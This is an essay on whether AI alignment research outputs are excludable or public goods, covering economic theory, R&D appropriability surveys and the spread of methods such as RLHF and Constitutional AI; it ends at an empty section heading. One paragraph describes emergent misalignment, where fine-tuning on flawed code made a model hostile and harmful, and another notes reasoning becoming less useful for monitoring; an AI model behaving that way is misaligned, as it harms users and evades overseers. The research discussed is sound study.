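# Excludability of alignment research outputs: what AI developers can keep to themselves and what rivals can use for free

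## Public, club, common-pool and private goods

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Companies that develop large AI models, universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes all do it. An alignment research output is any usable idea, tool, dataset, trained model or skill that this work produces. It is excludable if its maker can keep it, at reasonable cost, from people who have not paid for it or received permission. Excludability matters because developers compete. If a company pays for alignment research but cannot keep the results to itself, its rivals can use them without paying, and rivals who expect this have less reason to spend their own money. Economists call investing less for this reason free-riding.

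Alignment research produces five main kinds of output. Much of the work concerns post-training, the stage after a language model has been trained on bulk text, when developers shape how it behaves. Researchers publish ideas about how to do this. They also release open tools, datasets and tests, such as a set of questions for measuring how often a model gives in to harmful requests. They train helper models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers to steer its training, and safety classifiers, which flag or block harmful inputs and outputs. Teams also build up know-how, part of it tacit, meaning that people have the skill but have not written it down and perhaps cannot. The fifth kind is safety-tuned weights, the stored numbers that make up a model after post-training for safe behaviour.

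A competitor can download a published paper in seconds but might need years to match an experienced team. Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable.

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival when one person's use leaves less or none of it for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry contrasts a grain of rice, which Sally cannot have once Bob has eaten it, with a Bruckner symphony, which she can enjoy without taking any of it away from him. A good is excludable when its owner can keep others from using it, as a landowner can with a field. A streetlight is not excludable, because whoever pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from walking home by it.

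Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) treated rivalry as purely technological and excludability as dependent on both technology and law. Encryption or a legal ban on copying, for instance, can make a computer program's code excludable. Romer classed a parking space at a shopping centre as rival, since two cars cannot occupy it at once, but effectively non-excludable, because guarding it would cost too much relative to its value.

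Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of goods. Each cell below holds an everyday example and one from AI.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread; an hour of a safety researcher's time | Club good: a film in a cinema; a training method that one developer uses in secret |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea; a public test that loses its worth as developers train models on its questions | Public good: street lighting; a published training method |

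The test measures a model's behaviour only if the model has not learned the answers. Each developer who trains on the questions, whether deliberately or by scraping them with the rest of the web, makes the scores less informative for others, and nobody can prevent this once the questions are online.

A published training method can be a public good even though it is useless to anyone without a model to train. The philosopher Angela Kallhoff's version of the definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, allows for this. A lighthouse helps only people with boats, but it is still a public good because any sailor can use it. It would be a club good if only sailors on an approved list could use it.

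### Where the table comes from

Paul Samuelson usually gets the credit for the theory of public goods because of a three-page paper from 1954. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* draws on letters and drafts by Samuelson and the economist Richard Musgrave to show that the history is more complicated. Samuelson's definition contained only joint consumption, meaning that one person's use subtracts nothing from another's. Musgrave thought for years that exclusion mattered most, because people who can't be excluded don't need to pay. In a 1959 footnote, he gave the example of a circus, where everyone in the tent watches the same show but the market still works well because the owner sells tickets.

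Samuelson disagreed in an unpublished draft from the same year, replying that bread is a private good because once one person eats a loaf, nobody else can, whoever owns the bakery. He granted that a toll collector could be stationed on an uncrowded road, but asked, "But should we?" He reasoned that an extra car adds no cost, so turning it away is pure waste.

Musgrave came to treat the two properties as separate criteria in a 1966 conference paper, published in 1969. The two-by-two table first appeared in 1973, in a textbook he wrote with Peggy Musgrave, with case numbers in its cells. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom were the first to put examples in the cells, in 1977. James Buchanan had already worked out the theory of club goods in a 1965 paper on groups whose paying members share a good, up to the point where crowding spoils it, and keep everyone else out.

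### A secret is a club good

A training method that a developer keeps secret is a club good whose club has one member. Secrecy makes the method excludable, but the method is still non-rival because a second developer could use it without making the first one's training runs go any worse. It resembles Samuelson's toll road, which has room for everybody but a barrier across it. People often call a secret method a private good, presumably because a private company holds it, but a good is private only if it is also rival, meaning that one party's use leaves less for others.

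When one developer uses a computer chip, another has to do without it, but the first developer gains from using it. Withholding an alignment method from a rival brings no such offsetting gain, because the owner's models are no safer when the rival's models lack it.

Someone does have to pay for the road, though, and Romer's paper explains why a power to exclude may be what gets it built. Romer imagined a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte hard disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output, and the firm needs no second design. If the firm had also spent twice as long on the design, and so arrived at a 30-megabyte drive, doubling everything would have tripled the storage it produced. Write A for the non-rival inputs, X for the rival ones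 and F for output. For any λ greater than 1,

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), and therefore F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

as long as A is productive at all. It follows that a firm which sells its drives at the cost of making one more will earn just enough to cover wages and capital, with nothing left for the design. Either the public pays for A, or the firm charges more than marginal cost, which it can do only if it can keep others from using the design for free.

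Romer described technology as "a nonrival, partially excludable good", and methods for aligning models fit the description. Once researchers have worked out a method, a developer can apply it to every later model, paying again for the computing but not for the discovery. Excludability is a matter of degree, so the spillover share, the fraction of an output's usable value that a rival gets without paying, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

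### What is rival in alignment work

Researchers' time is the clearest case of a rival good. Romer illustrated rivalry with the ability to add. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once or solve many problems at the same time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Likewise, when an alignment researcher spends an hour on one company's model, no other company can use that hour.

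Computing power is rival for the same reason, so a safety classifier involves two goods: the trained classifier and the checks it performs. The trained classifier is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost, and it is a club good as long as its developer restricts access to it. Each check is a private good, because it occupies a chip that could have been doing something else. A developer that lets outsiders send messages to its classifier can therefore run out of capacity. Giving them the file avoids this problem because they run it on their own chips.

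Know-how is harder to classify, and economists disagree about whether it is rival. Romer counted skills as rival because they live in a human body. *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (2015), a blog post on growth theory, argues that they are non-rival, using the tennis player Roger Federer as its example. Federer's skills are highly excludable because they are extremely hard to copy, but Djokovic and Nadal acquired enough of them through years of gruelling practice to beat him sometimes, and Federer still had them too. The two positions are compatible if the skill is treated as separate from the hours of the person who has it. Two companies can have the same sense of how to run post-training without spoiling the model, but the same team cannot work at both at once. A company that hires away a researcher therefore takes rival hours from the former employer and may also gain a non-rival skill.

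Federer did lose matches, and a developer whose alignment method makes its models more reliable, and thus easier to sell, will likewise lose customers if a competitor adopts the method. The method is still nonrival, because it works exactly as well as before and only the profit from being the only one to have it has shrunk. If lost sales counted as rivalry, almost everything a company knows would be rival and the club cell would be nearly empty. Lost sales are better understood as a motive for excluding people.

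### Fences change

An output's place in the table can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of radio, which was a public good until digital technology let broadcasters shut out listeners who had not paid. Law can also change whether a good is excludable. If locks became very expensive, or the police stopped pursuing car thieves, cars would become non-excludable without any change in the cars. *The Ostroms and the Contestable Nature of Goods* (2022) argues against treating exclusion and jointness of use, the Ostroms' two attributes, as fixed and intrinsic to a good. The corners of the table are also idealisations. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter of Buchanan's 1968 book, describes the strict definition of a pure public good as "highly restrictive".

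The encyclopedia entry suggests that a good may be public because of how people provide it and not because of its nature, since nobody has a reason to invent ways of charging for a good that a government gives away. This matters for alignment research because machine learning researchers have long posted papers and code online for free. The field has had little reason to develop ways of excluding people, and some of its outputs may look like public goods only because no one has seriously tried to withhold them. What leaked when the field was open is therefore weak evidence of what would leak from a company that wanted to keep its research secret.

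### The technique and the lower risk

People value a safety technique largely because it lowers the chance that an AI system does serious harm. That lower risk is a different good from the technique discussed so far, and it has a different place in the table. If the risk of a worldwide disaster falls, it falls for everyone. One person's greater safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. No one can opt out of the benefit, and no one can limit it to people who pay.

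A developer that keeps a safety technique secret can still reduce the risk to everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers A and B each have a model with an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. If A discovers a technique that halves the risk from its own model and tells nobody, the combined risk drops to 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%. B's owners, staff and customers all benefit from that drop, although they paid nothing for it and may never learn that the technique exists. If A had shared the technique and it had halved B's risk too, the combined risk would have dropped to 1.99%.

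So even if secrecy works perfectly and B can't free-ride on the technique, B can still free-ride on the safety A gets from it. Secrecy also deprives everyone, including A, of the half of the possible reduction that would have come from B's model. If the technique also makes A's product better behaved, A can keep that commercial benefit to itself, because only its customers get the product.

How much a secret technique protects the world depends on how different developers' efforts combine. AI Impacts (2016), in an early discussion of safe AI as a global public good, used a classification from the economist Scott Barrett. Some goods need a single best effort, such as deflecting an asteroid, some depend on the weakest link, such as eradicating a disease, and others depend on everybody's total effort. The AI Impacts post considered a scenario in which governments lead the development of superintelligent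 AI, and it placed the technical problem of making such a system safe, taken in isolation, in the single-best-effort class. It treated restraint by governments that might seize the benefits for themselves as a separate good that was harder to secure.

The single-best-effort label fits if the first superintelligent system settles what happens afterwards. If A builds that system, A's secrecy leaves nobody less protected. The label fits much less well if several developers compete. The two-developer sum above is then more accurate, and the weakest-link case is more accurate still if one careless developer is enough to cause the disaster that matters. In that case, a technique that only the most careful developer has protects hardly anyone until the others get it.

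### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the public-good view. It starts from the same four-way table and gives global examples: a cross-border oil reserve is a private good, a satellite network a club good, ocean fish a common good and a stable climate a public good. The paper argues that AI safety is also a public good, because its benefits reach everyone and individual companies cannot capture them in full. Since the costs fall on whoever does the work, markets may supply too little of it.

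Blomquist and colleagues compared four international documents from 2024 and found that each identified the public good in AI safety differently. A statement by leading AI scientists who met in Venice used the term for safety protocols and verification methods. The Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy specialists, applied it to scientific understanding. A report launched in Shanghai applied it to the capacity to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body to several of these things as well as infrastructure. The secret technique described above is a counterexample to the Venice statement, which treats techniques themselves as public goods.

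Blomquist and colleagues take a more careful position, separating the "core" good, a world with safe AI systems, from the tools that help to provide it. They concede that those tools "may themselves be excludable or rivalrous", and count computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent as both. They add that safety measures are often closely tied to measures that make AI systems more capable, so competing states may want to keep them private, but that this need not make the core good any less public. Their distinction is sound, and is the same as the one between a technique and the lower risk it produces.

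Their argument about knowledge is weaker. They write that advances in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) or in robustness may be "temporarily restricted through intellectual property protections" but eventually influence practice across the field, and they point to the field's tradition of open preprints and open-source code. But researchers chose to be open, so the tradition does not show that a company could not hold a method back, and "temporarily" might mean a month or five years. The lead time (how long the maker has an output before rivals have an equivalent) could easily differ between a published idea, a classifier on a company's own servers and the habits of an experienced team. Their research agenda also leaves open whether patents or trade secrets sometimes make the benefits of a safety measure excludable while its failures could harm everyone. One such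 case would be a developer that keeps its safety technique from rivals and then deploys a model on which the technique fails.

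## Degrees of excludability and how to measure them

A company can usually keep a method from its rivals for a while, but a rival that spends enough can usually develop something similar. The more money and time this takes, the more excludable the method is. A method that would take a rival three years and most of the original budget to work out is highly excludable, even if the company has explained the general idea in public. Keeping the documents secret does little to make a method excludable if a competitor could work it out in a weekend.

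A study of about 20 industrial innovations, which the economist Edwin Mansfield described in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, supports treating exclusion as a cost. Mansfield and his colleagues measured the gap between each innovation's return to society and its return to the firm behind it. The gap tended to be wider for innovations that competitors could imitate cheaply. Once they held the cost of imitation constant, a patent made little or no difference. This is plausible, because a patent matters mainly by making imitation more expensive. Mansfield warned, however, that the sample was small and old.

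### Means of exclusion

The simplest way to exclude rivals is secrecy. It requires no lawyers, but the company has to limit what its staff publish and discuss, and it has no legal claim against a rival that makes the same discovery independently. A patent gives the company such a claim, so it protects an inventor in exactly the cases where secrecy fails because more than one firm has found the same thing (*The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection*, 2023). But the inventor has to publish a description of the invention, and the protection is temporary.

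A developer can also sell the use of something without handing it over. Customers of a paid AI service send messages to a model on the developer's computers and get answers back, but never receive the model's weights. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* mentions a physical version of this, in which electronics firms encased products in epoxy resin to deter imitators.

A company can use licences and contracts to restrict the people it has to give access to. A licence may let a customer use a model but forbid using its answers to train a competing one, and an employment contract may forbid staff to talk about their work or to join a competitor. Such terms bind only the people who agreed to them, and they give little protection if the company can't tell when someone breaks them.

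A company that doesn't want to keep a method secret forever can delay publishing it. Its researchers still get credit and rivals still get the method, but only after the company has had months or years of exclusive use.

Firms often combine several of these means. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) cites chemical firms that patent some elements of an innovation and keep others secret. An AI developer can do much the same by publishing a paper and keeping the code secret. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) notes that code is hard to reconstruct from a paper, since a neural network's results can depend on the computing set-up and on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training.

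### Routes of leakage

Rivals can read a company's papers and patents, hire its employees, take its products apart or steal its files. They can also do the research themselves, perhaps helped by knowing that somebody else has succeeded. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 American research managers in 130 lines of business how well the legal routes work. The managers answered for their industry as a whole, so that nobody had to reveal their own firm's practices. They rated each route from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), with these average results:

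| How rivals learn about an innovation | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Doing independent research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Patent documents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

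Independent research ranked first, which limits what secrecy can achieve. A company can keep its documents perfectly secure and still lose its lead if a competent team elsewhere is working on the same problem. Licensing ranked second, but it isn't leakage, because the innovator agrees to it and usually gets paid.

Industries varied widely around these averages. Levin and colleagues sorted them into rough groups and found 43 industries in which hiring the innovator's researchers was the best way to learn about a new process, with an average rating of 5.1. AI may well resemble those industries, since researchers move between developers and take their experience with them. The survey didn't cover theft, so it can't show how much a rival could gain by breaking in and copying a model's weights.

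### Secrecy, patents and being first

The same managers also rated ways of protecting an innovation. For new production processes, lead time averaged 5.11, secrecy 4.31 and patents 3.52. For new products, lead time averaged 5.41, and patents (4.33) rated above secrecy (3.57). Levin and colleagues explained that secrecy protects processes better than products because a firm can use a new process out of public view, but it has to sell a new product to customers and wants to advertise what is new about it.

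The managers said the main weakness of patents was that competitors could legally "invent around" them. Patents worked best in the chemical industries, probably because it is easy to check whether two molecules are identical. It is much harder to show that components of two complicated machines do the same work in substantially the same way.

In a 1994 survey, Cohen and colleagues received answers from 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. They asked managers what percentage of their laboratory's recent innovations each method, such as secrecy or patents, had effectively protected. A percentage is easier to interpret than a seven-point scale, although it counts a trivial innovation the same as a hugely profitable one. Secrecy and lead time each protected just over 50% of product innovations, and patents ranked last among the main methods. For process innovations, secrecy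 ranked first, ahead of lead time.

Secrecy became much more prominent between the two surveys. Among the 33 industries that Cohen and colleagues could match, it ranked first or second for protecting products in none in 1983 but in 24 in 1994. They didn't know why. A change in the wording of the questions seems unlikely to explain the rise, because a 1995 pilot survey by the National Science Foundation used a scale like the older one and still found secrecy just behind lead time. Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods. How effective secrecy is therefore seems to depend on the decade and the country as well as on the technology.

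### Months and costs

Lead time protects a firm only until its rivals catch up. In a 1985 study, Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly information reached their rivals. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they learned the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year.

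These figures are probably rougher than they look. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, analysed a 2014 survey that asked firms in Flanders similar questions. In trial interviews, managers could easily say whether a decision had leaked or a product had been copied, but struggled to say how long this had taken, even roughly. The economists therefore mostly analysed whether leaks happened, not how fast. They found that leakage made imitation more likely, and that firms with more patents were imitated less without leaking significantly more.

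A rival that knows about an innovation still has to reproduce it. Levin and colleagues asked how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. In 84 of 129 industries, the median answer for a major unpatented process was one to three years. In 104 of 127 industries, the median cost was 51% to 100% of the innovator's own research spending. Typical innovations were quicker to duplicate, and the most common median answer for a typical unpatented process was six months to a year.

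Mansfield and two colleagues had found similar results in 1981 for 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitating a product legally cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. The cost ratio again varied widely, and for about half of the products it was either below 0.40 or above 0.90. Roughly one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as it had cost to develop. In many of those cases the innovator had a technological edge, often because of know-how from long experience that no patent revealed. Patents slowed competitors less than one might expect, raising the cost of imitation by a median of 11%. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

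Even published knowledge takes time to spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how fast ideas move through the American economy. It found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology. Citations probably exaggerate the delay, since a firm can use a paper long before it publishes anything that cites it.

### What carries over to software and AI

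This evidence comes from manufacturing, and most of it is decades old. The contrast between processes and products is probably the part that carries over best to AI. A method for training a model is a process, and customers see only the finished model, so secrecy should protect the method fairly well. Patents should protect it less well, because their owner would have trouble finding out what a competitor does inside its own data centre, and even more trouble proving that it uses the same method.

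Mansfield's figures for imitation costs apply less well to digital outputs. They include pilot plants, equipment and the expense of starting up manufacturing and marketing. A rival that obtains a file of code, data or weights has almost nothing left to build and needs only the chips to run it, while a rival without the file may have to repeat much of the original work. Copying a digital output can therefore cost almost nothing or nearly as much as the original, and an average such as 65% may describe neither case.

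Selling online access to a model also reveals less than selling a pump, which the buyer can take apart. Users can only ask the model questions, but they can ask a great many and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation.

A one-year lead is modest for a pump manufacturer, but in AI it can cover several generations of models.

The managers in the surveys wanted to protect profits, and they rated lead time highly partly because of the sales a firm makes while it is the only seller. A developer with an exclusive safety method earns extra sales only if its customers care about what the method does. Alignment researchers often publish explanations and code because they want others to use them, so fast copying doesn't necessarily mean that the work would have been hard to keep exclusive.

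### Spillover share and lead time

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), an article about insuring AI developers, gives "considerable spillovers" as one reason companies do too little safety research. The spillover share, β, is the fraction of an output's value that a rival gets for free.

Suppose that developer A invents a training method that cuts the share of harmful requests its model gives in to from 10% to 2%. Developer B's model also starts at 10%, and would also reach 2% with the complete method. But B has only A's published paper, without the training data, and gets down to 6%. Then

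β = (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5

B might later reach 2% through its own research, but it would have to pay for that research, so the further improvement doesn't count towards β. If A also released the data and B got down to 3%, β would rise to 7/8, or about 0.88.

Imitation costs give a cruder estimate. If an imitator gets an equivalent product for 65% of the original cost, it saves 35%, which suggests a β of about 0.35. This probably understates how much knowledge spilled over, because an imitator would have to pay for a factory and a marketing campaign even if it knew everything the innovator knew.

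Lead time is how long A has the method before B has an equivalent. Suppose A spends 20 months on development and B, at Mansfield's average ratio, needs 0.70 × 20 = 14 months to imitate the result. If B hears nothing until A has finished, A's lead is 14 months. If B learns of the project 12 months after A begins and can start imitating immediately, B finishes in month 26 and A's lead shrinks to 6 months.

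The value of a lead depends on how long the method stays useful. If a better one replaces it 24 months after A finishes, B gets 10 months of use if it heard late and 18 if it heard early. If the better method arrives after 6 months, B gets no use out of its copy in either case. A short lead can therefore make a short-lived output almost fully excludable, while an output that stays useful for a decade will benefit rivals for most of that time unless the lead is very long.

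### Five questions about an output

A single score can't capture how open a developer is, because a developer can share one thing freely and guard another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes openness as "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning a list of separate numbers. The list covers source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals.

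Each of these is a matter of degree. Bostrom pointed out that even the most open laboratories of the time could have been more open, for instance by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow research conversations, or by hiring out their staff as consultants to other groups. He also observed that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have a temporary monopoly even after explaining it to everyone. Krakovna showed that a developer could divide even a single dimension, for example by releasing the code that specifies what a system should aim for and keeping the code that trains the system to achieve it.

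The outputs of alignment research differ in the same way, so it makes sense to assess each kind separately. Five questions are enough to place an output on the scale from fully kept to fully shared, and to tell whether it is rival:

1. Can a rival get it without consent? The answer should separate legal routes, such as reading a paper or rediscovering the idea, from theft and breach of contract, because a company can't sue anyone for using the legal ones unless it has a patent. A rival may also get only part of the output, as B did from A's paper.

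2. What does copying or rebuilding cost, as a share of the original cost? For anything digital there are two answers, one for a rival that has the file and one for a rival that doesn't.

3. How long does the lead last? A number of months means little until one compares it with how long the output stays useful.

4. Does wider use lower its worth? This is the question of rivalry, and it separates a published training method from a public test that developers can train on.

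5. Does it work on another developer's model? A filter that reads ordinary text can check the answers of almost any language model. A tool that depends on the internal structure of one particular model may be useless on another, and then β is close to 0 even if the maker puts the tool online for everyone.

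## Published ideas and papers

A published method is the closest thing in alignment research to a pure public good, because its author can't take it back once thousands of people have a copy. But to use it, a rival still needs computing power, enough skill to make the steps work, and often a paid team of human raters. The paper may also leave out details that took its authors months to get right.

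In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development published by three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. Two human-feedback methods are old enough that their spread can be traced from the first paper to rivals' models.

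### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula, such as a good backflip. Their method has three steps, which repeat as the system improves:

1. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.
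2. Another model, the reward model, learns to predict which clip people will pick.
3. The system practises by trial and error, with the reward model scoring its attempts.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

OpenAI later applied the method to text. In March 2022 its researchers described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used almost the same training for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

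After the InstructGPT paper came out in March 2022, rivals soon described their own models trained on human feedback. Anthropic described an assistant in April, DeepMind described one called Sparrow in September, and Meta described its Llama 2 models in July 2023.

Anthropic's and DeepMind's use of the method is weak evidence that rivals need only the paper to adopt it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper, so DeepMind had the method from the start, and two of the OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic. Meta is a better test because all of those researchers worked elsewhere. It got the method for free but still had to collect more than a million human comparisons of its own.

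*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists free-riding on the front-runner's research and having better information about the market among the advantages of entering late. Meta had both advantages, and by 2023 the demand for ChatGPT was obvious. Delaney and colleagues note that the method began as a safety technique but also makes models more helpful to users. That helpfulness probably explains much of its spread, so a safety method that doesn't improve the product may spread more slowly even if it is just as free.

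### Constitutional AI

People who rate answers are slow and expensive, and somebody has to read all the harmful ones. In December 2022, Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI that replaces most of this work with a written list of principles, the constitution. It works roughly like this:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in the light of one of the principles, and rewrites it.
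2. Researchers train the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better.
4. Researchers train a reward model on those choices and use it as before.

In the original version, people still judged which answers were helpful, and the model's judgements replaced theirs only on harmfulness. The paper includes the principles. Anthropic has used the method on its Claude models since 2023, though it says its approach has changed a lot.

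Google researchers tested the central idea in a September 2023 paper on AI feedback and found that it worked about as well as human feedback for training a model to summarise text. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 that it had used "the constitutional AI approach", with the model's own votes as the feedback. Anthropic had published its paper on the approach two years earlier, and DeepSeek owed it nothing for using the method.

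DeepSeek used the method on open-ended questions, which have no correct answer to check against, and reported better results on subjective evaluations. Anthropic had developed it mainly to make a model harmless. A rival that gets a safety method for free can use only the part that improves its product. The spillover share can therefore be high for the method's commercial value and low for its safety value.

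### A recipe from 2025

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws began to give harmful advice and make hostile remarks about humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers can use their recipe to produce a badly behaved model at low cost and test safety techniques on it.

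By June 2025, researchers at OpenAI had reproduced the effect and published a study of what changes inside the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic used models with emergent misalignment, among others, to develop ways of finding hidden behaviours. The two companies are competitors, and neither had paid for the recipe their researchers used.

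Borrowing is harder to see when developers train the models they sell. In December 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. Anthropic says it trains Claude on data that helps the model learn and understand its constitution. The two approaches look similar, but Anthropic traces its approach to Constitutional AI, and its description is too short for an outsider to tell whether the approach also draws on OpenAI's work. Developers therefore probably borrow more than they acknowledge.

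### Four layers of one result

A company that says it has "published" a safety method may have released very little of what it would take to get the same result. It helps to separate four layers, here for Constitutional AI:

| Layer | What it contains | What a rival without it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A model can judge answers against written principles | Think of it independently |
| Written recipe | The order of the steps, the wording of the prompts, the training settings | Find them by trial and error |
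| Data | Harmful requests, rewritten answers, comparisons between answers | Generate them or pay people to write them |
| Trained artefact | The reward model and the finished assistant | Pay for the computing and do the training |

Publishing a paper always reveals the idea and usually part of the method. Most of the costs are in the data and the training, and a developer can keep the data and the trained weights private without looking secretive. OpenAI described in some detail how it trained InstructGPT, but did not release the training data or the weights.

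### Constitutions and specifications

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI has published successive versions of its Model Spec since 2024.

Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* under a Creative Commons CC0 deed, which lets anyone use the text for any purpose without asking. OpenAI did the same with the February 2025 version of its Model Spec. A competitor could legally replace the word "Claude" with the name of its own model and train on the constitution. CC0 gives up copyright but not patents, so any invention behind the text may still be protected.

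A rival would get some help from the text of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude to read, and Claude uses it to produce training data: material that explains the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. A rival with a capable model could produce similar data, but it would have to work out for itself how much of each kind to make, how to remove bad examples, and when to use the data during training.

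OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people. OpenAI tries to keep the exact training recipe out of it, on the grounds that the recipe may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. This is a sensible way to write a specification, and it also means that rivals can't get the recipe from the Spec. They can learn something about OpenAI's plans, since the Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to reach within about three months.

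The text of OpenAI's Model Spec isn't enough to produce a well-behaved model. OpenAI also has the training recipe, the data and the trained model, yet it admits that its own models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind new rules or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to behave wrongly elsewhere.

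A competitor that copies the text saves the nontrivial effort of writing it. Dozens of people at OpenAI have contributed passages to the Spec, and many changes came from public feedback. But the companies lose little by giving the text away, and they gain critics who can point out when a model breaks its own rules. The free licence doesn't mean they are equally willing to share the training.

### When two groups find the same thing

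Secrecy can't protect a lead against independent discovery. Something close to this happened in interpretability research in 2026, on the question of whether single neurons can be interpreted.

A neuron is a small unit in a network that activates to varying degrees as the network processes its input. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one recognisable concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are extra models they train to separate the concepts.

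Several groups then returned to neurons within a year. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse as the units from sparse autoencoders, meaning roughly that only a few matter for any one piece of text. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

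These results are related but distinct. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes a neuron activate and what it adds to the model's output. One of their neurons responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. The connection is that it adds the name "John" both times, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist.

The dates don't prove that the groups worked independently, either. Cammarata's essay was already public when Shone and Dunlap posted their findings. All of them could also draw on the same older literature. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, cites some of that literature as its groundwork.

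If Goodfire had kept its result secret and Shone and Dunlap had still reached it, Goodfire's lead would have lasted three to eight weeks, depending on when in October the result was ready to publish. Anyone who had read the January paper would have had part of the idea for most of the year. If Shone and Dunlap needed the essay, the lead would have been longer, but would very probably not have lasted several years.

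Several groups tend to make findings like these because researchers read the same papers and can download the same open models, and because developers build similar systems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also wrote that OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Each company had tested its own models and found much the same problem. A developer should be able to keep a finding secret for longer if it depends on something only that developer has, such as the records of its own training runs.

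Keeping a finding secret also means nobody else checks it. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of one model and found that its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Goodfire got this correction for free because it had published the finding.

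### A result without its recipe

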